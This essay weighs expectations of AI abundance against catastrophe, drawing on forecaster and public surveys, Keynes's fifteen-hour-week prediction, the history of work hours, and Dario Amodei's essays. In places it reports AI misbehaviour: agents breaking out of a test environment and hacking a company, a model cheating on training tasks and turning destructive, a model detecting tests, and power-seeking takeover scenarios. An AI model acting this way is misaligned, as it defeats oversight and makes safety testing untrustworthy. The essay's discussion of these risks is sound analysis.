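# Abundance or catastrophe by default: what each expectation about advanced AI implies for human purpose

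## The two expectations and what "by default" means

Many of the people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to overtake human experts at most mental work. Some expect that, unless something goes wrong, this will bring great wealth, with cheap goods and medicine and little need for anyone to hold a job. Others expect AI to kill everyone, or permanently end human control over the future, unless people act to prevent it. Both expectations matter for decisions such as what to study, whether to pursue a career and what to spend a life on.

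Powerful AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work and can act on its own for long stretches. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human, or than humanity as a whole, at nearly every mental task. Forecasters often ask instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some define less strictly than powerful AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) counts a commercial system as AGI once it beats a 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet that definition and still be some way short of powerful AI.

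Abundance is a condition in which goods, services and medicine are so cheap that few people need to work to live well. Catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Both could occur together in a world where people are comfortable and well fed but have permanently lost control over the future, a loss they might not notice for some time.

Much of the disagreement is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Fortune (2026) describes misalignment as a gap between a system's goals or behaviour and its developers' intentions, one that may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or capability. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one will behave. Alignment also doesn't guarantee a good result, since an aligned system could faithfully serve a tyrant.

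### Three meanings of "by default"

People who say that AI will bring abundance or catastrophe "by default" may mean any of three things. They may mean that this outcome will follow if nobody makes a special effort, or that it will follow if things continue as they are, with the safety research, company rules and laws already in place. Or they may mean that it is the most probable outcome, taking into account what people will do later, once they have better ideas or have had a serious scare.

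Suppose two engineers agree on the chance of catastrophe. They put it at 80% if nobody works on alignment and 60% if today's efforts continue unchanged. They also see a two-in-three chance that a serious accident will push governments into much stricter control, which would cut the risk to 12%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then one-third of 60% plus two-thirds of 12%, or 28%. Assume the other 72% is the chance of abundance. One engineer calls catastrophe the default because it is the more likely outcome if people do nothing or carry on as now, while the other calls abundance the default because it is the more likely outcome overall.

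They don't disagree about AI. They shouldn't disagree about the worth of safety work either, since that depends on how much the work lowers the risk, and they have the same figures for that. But the choice of word matters in practice, because "abundance by default" sounds as if people can stop worrying, when the 72% depends on many of them continuing to worry.

Published estimates are often vague on this point. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several from people in the field. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who gives that last estimate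 could still think extinction unlikely if they expected governments to step in. The three figures are not directly comparable because their time frames and conditions differ.

The spread is wider outside that group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to under 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Some of these people mean extinction by "doom" and others include permanent disempowerment, and the figures depend heavily on what each person assumes about how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond. Some of the gap is surely real disagreement, but how much is hard to tell from the numbers alone.

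### Purpose, meaning and wellbeing

Purpose is having aims that give a person reasons to act. Meaning is the sense, or the fact, that a life is worthwhile beyond being pleasant. Wellbeing, the broadest of the three, is how well a life goes for the person living it, including their health, comfort and enjoyment. A person can easily have one without another. For example, someone nursing a dying parent may have a great deal of purpose but be miserable.

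They don't seem to go together across whole countries either. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu separates income, happiness, and meaning or purpose, and reviews how they move together. Life satisfaction rises with national income, but with diminishing returns, since each doubling of income goes with about the same gain. People in richer countries, however, report less of a sense that life has meaning or purpose. This is a correlation, as Marinescu stresses, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including religion, so it doesn't show that money destroys meaning. Still, it makes it hard to assume that abundance would supply meaning.

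Another distinction is between instrumental activities, which people do for the result, like filling in a tax return, and activities they do for their own sake, like dancing. Marinescu uses Aristotle's terms for the pair, *poiesis* for action aimed at a product and *praxis* for action done for itself. The example of *praxis* is Hirayama, the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and finds joy in it. Marinescu argues that the meaning comes from Hirayama's attitude and that the particular job hardly matters.

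But the example is weaker than it looks, because the toilets do need cleaning. Marinescu also draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who worries that automation will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world (the "severance problem") and remove their chances to contribute something of value to others (the "agency problem"). On Marinescu's account, Hirayama escapes both problems partly because he senses that his work matters. If a robot had cleaned every toilet before he arrived, he could still scrub them lovingly, but he'd be wrong to think the scrubbing mattered to anyone else.

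People do most paid work for a mixture of reasons. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a study supported by Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a third of the workers valued their job chiefly for its own sake, nearly a quarter for its social and community side, and 17% for status. Just over a quarter worked mainly for the money.

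An expectation about AI can affect a person's purpose in three ways. Most obviously, it can change whether they think there is a future to work for. The benefits of raising a child, planting an orchard or training for ten years as a surgeon come late, so a person who expects extinction soon has less reason to start. That person still has most of the usual reasons to have dinner with friends, because they enjoy it the same evening.

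Another question is whether anyone needs human work. If no one does, the future may be long and splendid, but it does not depend on any given person's effort. The surgeon's patients recover because a machine cures them. Instrumental activities again suffer most, this time because the result is guaranteed without effort rather than because effort cannot secure it.

Finally, humans may or may not still decide things. Someone who lives in comfort may still want to change a law or argue a town out of a bad plan, and these aims depend on human opinion being able to affect events. A loss of control could make such public aims pointless even if people could still pursue private ones, such as tending a garden or singing in a choir.

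People who expect abundance mainly face the worry that nobody needs them, while people who expect catastrophe face the worry that there is nothing to work towards. How far this holds depends a good deal on what "by default" means. Someone who thinks catastrophe will come only if nobody tries to prevent it has a very strong reason to act, while someone who thinks it is the most probable outcome whatever anyone does has very little reason to.

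### What researchers expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It also surveyed superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and members of the public, using the same questions. Most of the experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) predicted that AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public.

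On average, these experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity in importance, a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, the top of the scale. The median expert put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it around 2050. That date may well be too late, because the same experts guessed that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

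A question about overall impact can't show how many of the optimists also fear extinction. The usual reference for that is an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. One version of its question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so far above the median that it suggests a minority gave very high probabilities.

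The wording of the question had a limited effect on the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of four variants produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes another format, used in the 2022 survey, in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as extinction. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%. The same person often holds both expectations to some degree. Most respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad.

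Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions were written from the doomer's point of view and that some required respondents to assume that machines that outperform humans will exist. The second objection applies to the five-outcome question, which is about the effects of such machines, but not to the question about "future AI advances", where a sceptic could answer zero. The first is harder to dismiss, since people who find a survey silly tend not to fill it in.

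These researchers all gave an overall probability that took future precautions into account. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the question, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which moves the question towards what happens without special effort. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure. The difference can't be attributed to the added word alone, because people who attend an event about existential risk are not a random sample, and AI had improved for more than two years in between.

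People in the field have since become more openly uneasy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI could create a "dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

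The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from September 2026, describes video testimonies that the safety group Palisade Research collected from current and former lab staff. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said it was anybody's guess whether the world ends up "either curing cancer or losing every job or maybe all dead". The testimonies show that some of the people doing the work don't regard either outcome as settled, but they are no guide to the average view, because the people who volunteer for such a project are the worried ones.

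### What the public expects

The largest recent poll is Anthropic's (2026) Public Record survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov carried out online in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. They also marked which of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss was the top worry in every state, with 64% of respondents at least somewhat worried, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). The questions about hopes and harms had different formats, so the 64% and 48% figures don't show that fear outweighs hope.

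Fewer than half of the respondents in that survey worried about AI "going rogue". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents said there was a moderate risk that AI could wipe out humanity. The questions differ, so the size of any shift is uncertain, but people had a reason to become more worried after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face.

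Americans seem to expect AI to expand the economy but not employment. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports this finding from an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, whose overall attitude scored 42 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 83% of US adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 65% agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI left them with less meaningful work. Among workers, 70% called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose.

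In May, an earlier poll from the same centre, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), made people choose between two statements. Of the respondents, 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, while 36% chose the statement that freedom from routine tasks will let people find more of both. Responses were much less pessimistic when the centre's later survey asked whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish within five years, with 34% saying harder and 26% saying easier.

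In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that the firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Even among young people and non-voters, the most enthusiastic groups, fewer than 30% welcomed the chance to just pursue their interests. Respondents preferred a government guarantee of a job to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

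This seems to conflict with Jacobs's finding that most people would leave their present job if offered the same salary as a guaranteed income. Only a fifth would stay even if the guaranteed income were as much as 120% of their pay. Both results can be true. A person who quits today can still find another job or volunteer in a society that respects work, but that option has mostly gone in the world Blue Rose described. People may also misjudge how they'd feel without the other things a job provides, such as company and a daily routine.

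Most Americans also want humans to keep making the decisions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want their government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

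## Keynes's 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour week

The hope that technology will make most people rich and most work unnecessary is much older than AI. Its best-known version is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who gave it as a talk in 1928 to several small societies, including one at Winchester College. By the time he published it, the world was deep in a slump. Keynes thought the slump was hiding a much more important trend, and he asked what economic life would be like in a hundred years. Those years are nearly up, so people can now check his forecast.

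### The forecast of wealth

Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high in a century. For about four thousand years before 1700, he argued, they had never done much better than double. Then capital began to accumulate and inventions to multiply, and growth of this kind compounds. His illustration was the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I invested from Francis Drake's plunder of Spain in 1580. At 3¼% a year, he reckoned, it would have grown to £4 billion, about the value of all Britain's foreign investments in 1930. (Over 350 years that rate actually gives about £2.9 billion, but the point survives.)

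The 2% annual growth rate in Keynes's essay is for capital equipment, though people often apply it to his forecast of income. At that rate, capital equipment would be 7.2 times as large after a century, which Keynes rounded up to seven and a half. He separately put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1% a year. Income needs to grow by only 1.4% a year to rise fourfold in a century, and by 2.1% to rise eightfold.

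Keynes's forecast assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population, and that people would leave scientific matters to science. It also assumed that they would save enough, but he thought saving would look after itself if the other conditions were met. He therefore expected abundance by default, in the sense that the present course led there as long as these conditions held. He also expected "technological unemployment" along the way, as machines replaced workers faster than employers found new uses for them, but he regarded this as temporary.

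### The problem of leisure

More wealth brings more leisure only if people stop wanting more things. Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may have no limit, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they'd rather spend their remaining energy on things other than making money. His forecast depends on that preference, and he offered no evidence for it.

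Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out whatever work was left, not as a calculation of how much work the economy would need from each person. He thought most people would be unhappy with no work at all, and that three hours a day would be "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us".

Keynes thought a fifteen-hour week would only postpone humanity's "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He argued that evolution had fitted people for the struggle to subsist, and that winning it would deprive them of their traditional purpose. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown". As evidence, he cited well-to-do wives in England and the United States, many of whom no longer had to cook, clean and mend but could find nothing they enjoyed more. He also thought that most rich people with no duties or ties had "failed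 disastrously" to make good use of their leisure.

This is thin evidence, since Keynes cites no figures and the people he describes were unusual. Only about one in ten married British women had a job at the time, and many people frowned on those who did, so a wealthy wife may have suffered from being shut out of interesting work rather than from leisure itself. Keynes expected that with more experience people would manage better than the rich of 1930 did.

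Keynes's remedy was to care less about results. The "purposive" man, he wrote, doesn't love his cat but his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on for ever. Once scarcity ended, people could value activities for their own sake and admire those who take direct enjoyment in things. It would still make sense to work to relieve other people's poverty. But he told his readers not to live this way yet, because people would need greed and caution to get rich for at least another hundred years. In the meantime, they could make "mild preparations" by practising the arts of life.

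### Income and hours since 1930

Keynes's forecast about wealth has held up well. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per head in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level, or growth of about 2% a year. Britain passed fourfold growth in the 1990s but is unlikely to reach eightfold by 2030, because it has grown much more slowly since the 2008 financial crisis. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found American output per head on course to reach about eight times its 1929 level by 2029. This growth came despite a world war that broke out nine years after the essay appeared and a rough quadrupling of the world's population since its publication.

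Keynes's forecast of working hours was much less accurate. British men averaged about 48 hours a week in 1931 (2,500 a year) and 35 in 2011 (1,840 a year). In the United States, according to Friedman, the full-time week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, so Keynes was extending a real trend. The decline continued until 1970, when the week was just under 39 hours, and then more or less stopped. The week was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

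Newer figures include women and part-time workers, which makes them lower. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese labour institute's table of OECD data, lists an average of 1,882 hours for American workers in 1985 and 1,796 in 2024. The British average fell from 1,613 to 1,512 over the same period. At these rates, Americans would reach a fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, in about 460 years, and the British in about 280.

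Keynes correctly forecast how rich people would be, but not how they would live or who would be working. In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) count all Americans aged 20 to 59, with or without jobs, and find that they averaged about 30 hours of work a week in 1900 and almost exactly the same today. Men's hours fell, but women's rose to offset the decline.

These figures leave out housework, which Crafts includes in American estimates for people aged 25 to 54. Between 1930 and 1970, men's paid work fell from 44.7 to 40.1 hours a week, but their housework rose from 5.8 to 12 hours. Women's total paid and unpaid work fell from 56 hours to just under 55. Americans in this age group therefore gained almost no free time on average, even while the official workweek was shrinking.

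Keynes's forecast looks more accurate over a whole lifetime. At 1931 death rates, a British man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement, compared with 16.4 in 2011. Crafts calculates that a man's expected lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58%, slightly more than the 53% Keynes would probably have predicted, though Crafts has to guess what Keynes would have assumed about lifespans. Part of the extra time went on housework, and leisure alone rose by about 42%, compared with a predicted 56.5%.

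Nearly 70% of the extra time outside paid work comes in retirement, and it doesn't seem to have caused the "nervous breakdown" Keynes feared. Life satisfaction in Britain is higher at 70 than at any age between 20 and 65. But retired people have already had a working life and nobody expects them to have a job, so their satisfaction is fairly weak evidence against his fear.

### Why hours stayed high

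Britain's record is fairly normal by historical standards. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole world since 1800 and estimates that working hours fall by about 0.15% when output per hour rises by 1%. Given Britain's fivefold rise in income, this implies that hours would fall by about 25%, and British men's hours actually fell by 26%. Hours would have to respond more than twice as strongly for people to have both an eightfold rise in income and a fifteen-hour week. People have generally taken more of their gains as goods than as free time, and this preference needs explaining.

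Keynes's own essay suggests one answer, that needs for superiority never run out. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, reasoned that if people try to keep up with the rich, they should work longer when the rich pull away. They followed ten countries from 1963 to 1998 and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between high and middle earners went with 3.4% longer working hours. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 3 Doing the best you can* describes a similar pattern over the twentieth century, with hours falling most in countries where inequality fell most.

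Cowen (2017), in *Why Hasn't Economic Progress Lowered Work Hours More?*, objects that people may care more about their status relative to a brother-in-law than to Bill Gates, in which case more inequality needn't mean more work. The effect is also small, since an extra 3.4% is about an hour a week, while British men in 2011 worked twenty hours a week more than Keynes forecast. Still, if people everywhere are equally keen to outdo their neighbours, a comparison based on changes in inequality would miss most of the effect of this rivalry on hours.

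Friedman's explanation is that most Americans never got the eightfold rise. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. At the average rate for the whole period, income would grow to just over three and a half times its starting level in a century. The best evidence for this view is that the workweek stopped shrinking at about the same time as income growth slowed.

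But in Britain those who did best cut back least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people worked long hours because their incomes had disappointed them. Time diaries that Crafts cites show that highly educated men did 320 minutes of paid work a day in 1974 and 332 in 2014, while less educated men went from 356 to 318. Business Insider's *In 1930, economist John Keynes predicted we'd only work 15 hours* quotes the economist Richard Freeman, who wrote that "the workaholic rich replaced the idle rich". One likely reason for this change is that high earners lose more pay when they take an hour off.

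There are also far more things to buy, some of them hard to do without. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, Friedman notes, and now almost everyone has one, because a person without a phone is cut off from everyone else. Cars became necessities in cities laid out for driving. Such goods fit neither of Keynes's categories, since people need them because others have them, but not to feel superior. Longer lives also require more savings. Crafts estimates that a man retiring at 65 in 2011 needed savings about 1.6 times as large as in 1931 to keep up the same standard of living, so people have good reason not to cut their hours at 40.

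Another possibility is that people like their jobs more than they used to. The Roots of Progress, a blog, cites the economist Robert Gordon's estimate that "disagreeable" jobs, meaning farming, manual labour and domestic service, fell from 47% of American employment in 1910 to 3% in 2009. *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* models how steadily more pleasant work can keep hours roughly constant even though rising wages would otherwise lead people to work less. Many lottery winners keep working, which also suggests that people don't work only for the money. But Friedman points out that more pleasant work doesn't explain why American hours stopped falling in the 1970s, because workers had already been moving from farms and factories to offices for decades.

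Andreescu and colleagues put more weight on politics. Most of the fall in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were gaining strength, and hours have responded less to productivity since then. Gethin and Saez likewise find, across 160 countries, that national income explains little of the variation in hours, and that schooling, pensions, paid leave and limits on working time matter much more. An employee usually can't arrange a fifteen-hour week alone, and anyone who did would fall behind colleagues who worked longer.

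Few workers seem to be asking for a much shorter week. In surveys that Bowles and Park cite, most people preferred their current hours and pay to working fewer hours for less pay, and most workers in the European Community would have chosen a pay rise over a shorter week. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) estimates that the best length for the German workweek is 37 hours. These preferences come from people who live among full-time workers, so they can't show what people would want if everyone worked fifteen hours. I can't confidently name a single cause, but politics seems to best explain when and where hours fell, while the wish for more goods helps explain why so few people pressed for much shorter hours.

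All of these explanations depend on employers still wanting people's labour. Wages mostly rose with output, so an hour's pay bought more over time. Today's promises that AI will make work optional also rest on Keynes's assumption that wealth will turn into leisure for everyone, but they concern machines that could replace workers altogether. Friedman recalls a darker forecast by the economist James Meade, who suggested in 1965 that automated industries would need few workers. Wages would then fall, the owners of the machines would take most of the income, and everyone else would compete for jobs as "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids". Such a country could reach Keynes's eightfold figure while most of its people worked long hours for low pay.

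## Dario Amodei's essays: abundance if the risks are managed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to eventually do everything people now do for pay, and still thinks the result could be wonderful. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes the good outcome, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes the dangers on the way to it. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in people feeling hopeful about it. He acknowledges this, writing that AI companies praising their own technology can come across as propagandists. But the first essay gives dates and quantities, so its claims are easier to check than most optimistic claims about AI.

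### Powerful AI and how close it is

Amodei's forecast starts with powerful AI, which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment, and it can work alone for days or weeks, asking questions as needed. It has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, separately or in teams, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

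In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in mathematics it more or less has. An AI model refuted a long-standing conjecture in algebra with a counterexample that brute force was very unlikely to find, as Terence Tao discusses in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). AI can also work for long stretches. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

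AI does worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. A Nobel-level scientist needs that kind of judgement, so AI still seems to fall short of the definition in most fields. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei also thought such AI hadn't arrived yet, but he expected it if progress continued for another year or two.

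### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task would go if whoever was doing it were much smarter, and what would hold them back. Economists would say, for example, that the marginal return to pilots is low in an air force that has run out of planes, because more pilots would add little.

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. Some processes in the outside world take a fixed amount of time, such as cells that need days to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where accelerators can't test all the existing theories. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a huge gain in intelligence would improve predictions only slightly. Laws, habits and governments also slow progress, and an aligned AI would respect them. Finally, nothing can break the laws of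 physics. Over time, intelligence can get around some of these limits, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals.

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He pictures this AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods.

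Amodei gives several reasons for the tenfold figure. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Because many discoveries don't depend on each other, millions of AIs could pursue them at once. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and each takes time.

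Amodei argues that clinical trials are a less serious obstacle than they seem, since many are slow only because the drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He expects the "compressed 21st century" to end most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease, and perhaps to extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

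The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria and couldn't tell which would matter. A cleverer researcher would probably have recognised CRISPR's importance sooner, but perhaps only after investigating many other facts that led nowhere, each of which would have required experiments. The lifespan forecast is even weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer people died young, as Amodei acknowledges, and slowing ageing is a different problem.

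AI's recent results in mathematics are weak evidence of how fast medicine will advance, because the five limits hardly apply to mathematics. A proof needs no cell cultures or volunteers, and a computer can check it. Under Amodei's scheme, we would expect AI to succeed there.

### In what sense abundance is the default

Amodei writes that powerful market forces drive AI's development and many of its benefits, so both seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything". But the risks depend heavily on what people do, which is one reason he gives for his and Anthropic's talking about them more. Abundance is therefore the default in that the present course leads there if nothing goes badly wrong.

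But Amodei expects only part of the good outcome to happen by default. He is most confident about inventing cures. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a huge effort by charities and governments. He calls economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, since it can also help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. Market forces also don't guarantee an income to people whose labour nobody wants to buy. He suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer and that nobody has yet worked out the rest.

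Market forces also make the risks harder to manage. In the second essay, Amodei argues that AI is so valuable that societies find it very difficult to restrain it at all.

### The risks and the case against "doomerism"

In the second essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would see several risks. The newcomers might have goals of their own and take over. If they simply followed orders, a terrorist could use them to make a biological weapon, or a dictator could use them to seize power. Even if they only traded peacefully, they might put most people out of work and concentrate wealth among very few people. Rapid change could also cause unforeseen harm, for example if people became addicted to AI companions or lost their sense of purpose.

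Amodei thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act "decisively and carefully", though he gives no figure. He warns against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling.

Amodei mainly disputes the argument known as instrumental convergence, that AI trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He objects that people who don't build AI underestimate how often neat stories like this one turn out wrong. The argument depends on the assumption that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find instead that models learn many humanlike characters from their initial training text, and Amodei believes that later training mostly selects among them.

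Amodei accepts that an AI with a strange character could still be dangerous. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat on training tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat, because that would help them understand the tasks. The fix's success is reassuring, but hardly anyone would have predicted the problem or its solution. Testing may not catch the next such problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested. Amodei has good reason to deny that catastrophe is certain, but his case that the odds are good is much weaker.

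Amodei became more worried about the pace of AI during 2026. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue, though he thought that denying them chips could give democracies a few years to be more careful. In June he proposed that regulators block AI models that fail safety tests, much as they do with aircraft. By September he was saying "We need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He expects AI to cure most cancer, so his call for a delay suggests that he considers the risk of continuing at full speed substantial.

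### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Amodei finds the question of how people will earn a living harder than that of how they will find meaning. When machines did 90% of a farm job, he notes, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and when machines did nearly all of it, people moved to factories. He thinks a similar recovery is unlikely this time because AI is improving too fast for people to retrain, and at too many kinds of work at once. A junior lawyer can't switch to finance or consulting if AI has taken those jobs too. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

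A common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either write 100 reports or use robots to make 20 home visits to patients, while a human can write one report or make one visit. To make a visit, the AI gives up five reports and the human gives up only one. If the AI's owner gives the human four reports in exchange for a visit, both gain, because the human gets four reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gives up four reports for the visit instead of five.

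So there is a job for the human, but it may not pay enough to live on. An AI can make 20 visits in an hour, so nobody will pay a human more than a twentieth of the price of an AI-hour for one visit, unless they specifically want a human. If an AI-hour costs $100, the human can earn at most $5 an hour from visits, or $1 from reports. If the price falls to $10, the human can earn at most 50 cents an hour.

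A human visit also saves only three minutes of AI time. If hiring and instructing the human takes the AI longer than that, the trade isn't worth making. Amodei accepts in the first essay that comparative advantage would protect workers for a while, but in the second he warns that tiny transaction costs could remove that protection once AI is thousands of times more productive than people.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages in the long run if AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, an AI needs a certain amount of computing to match an hour of human work, and the amount depends on the kind of work. Workers do best in whichever of their tasks would take an AI the most computing. Their wage can't exceed A × C, where C is the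 computing an AI needs to match an hour of that task and A is the extra output from one more unit of computing. In the example, C is a twentieth of an AI-hour, because visits take an AI more computing than reports do.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and live performance. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

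Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, because the value of human work has an upper limit while computing keeps growing. If 1,000 people making home visits do the work of 50 AIs, they earn half of all income in an economy that also has 50 AIs. They earn 5% if it has 950 AIs, and 0.1% if it has 49,950.

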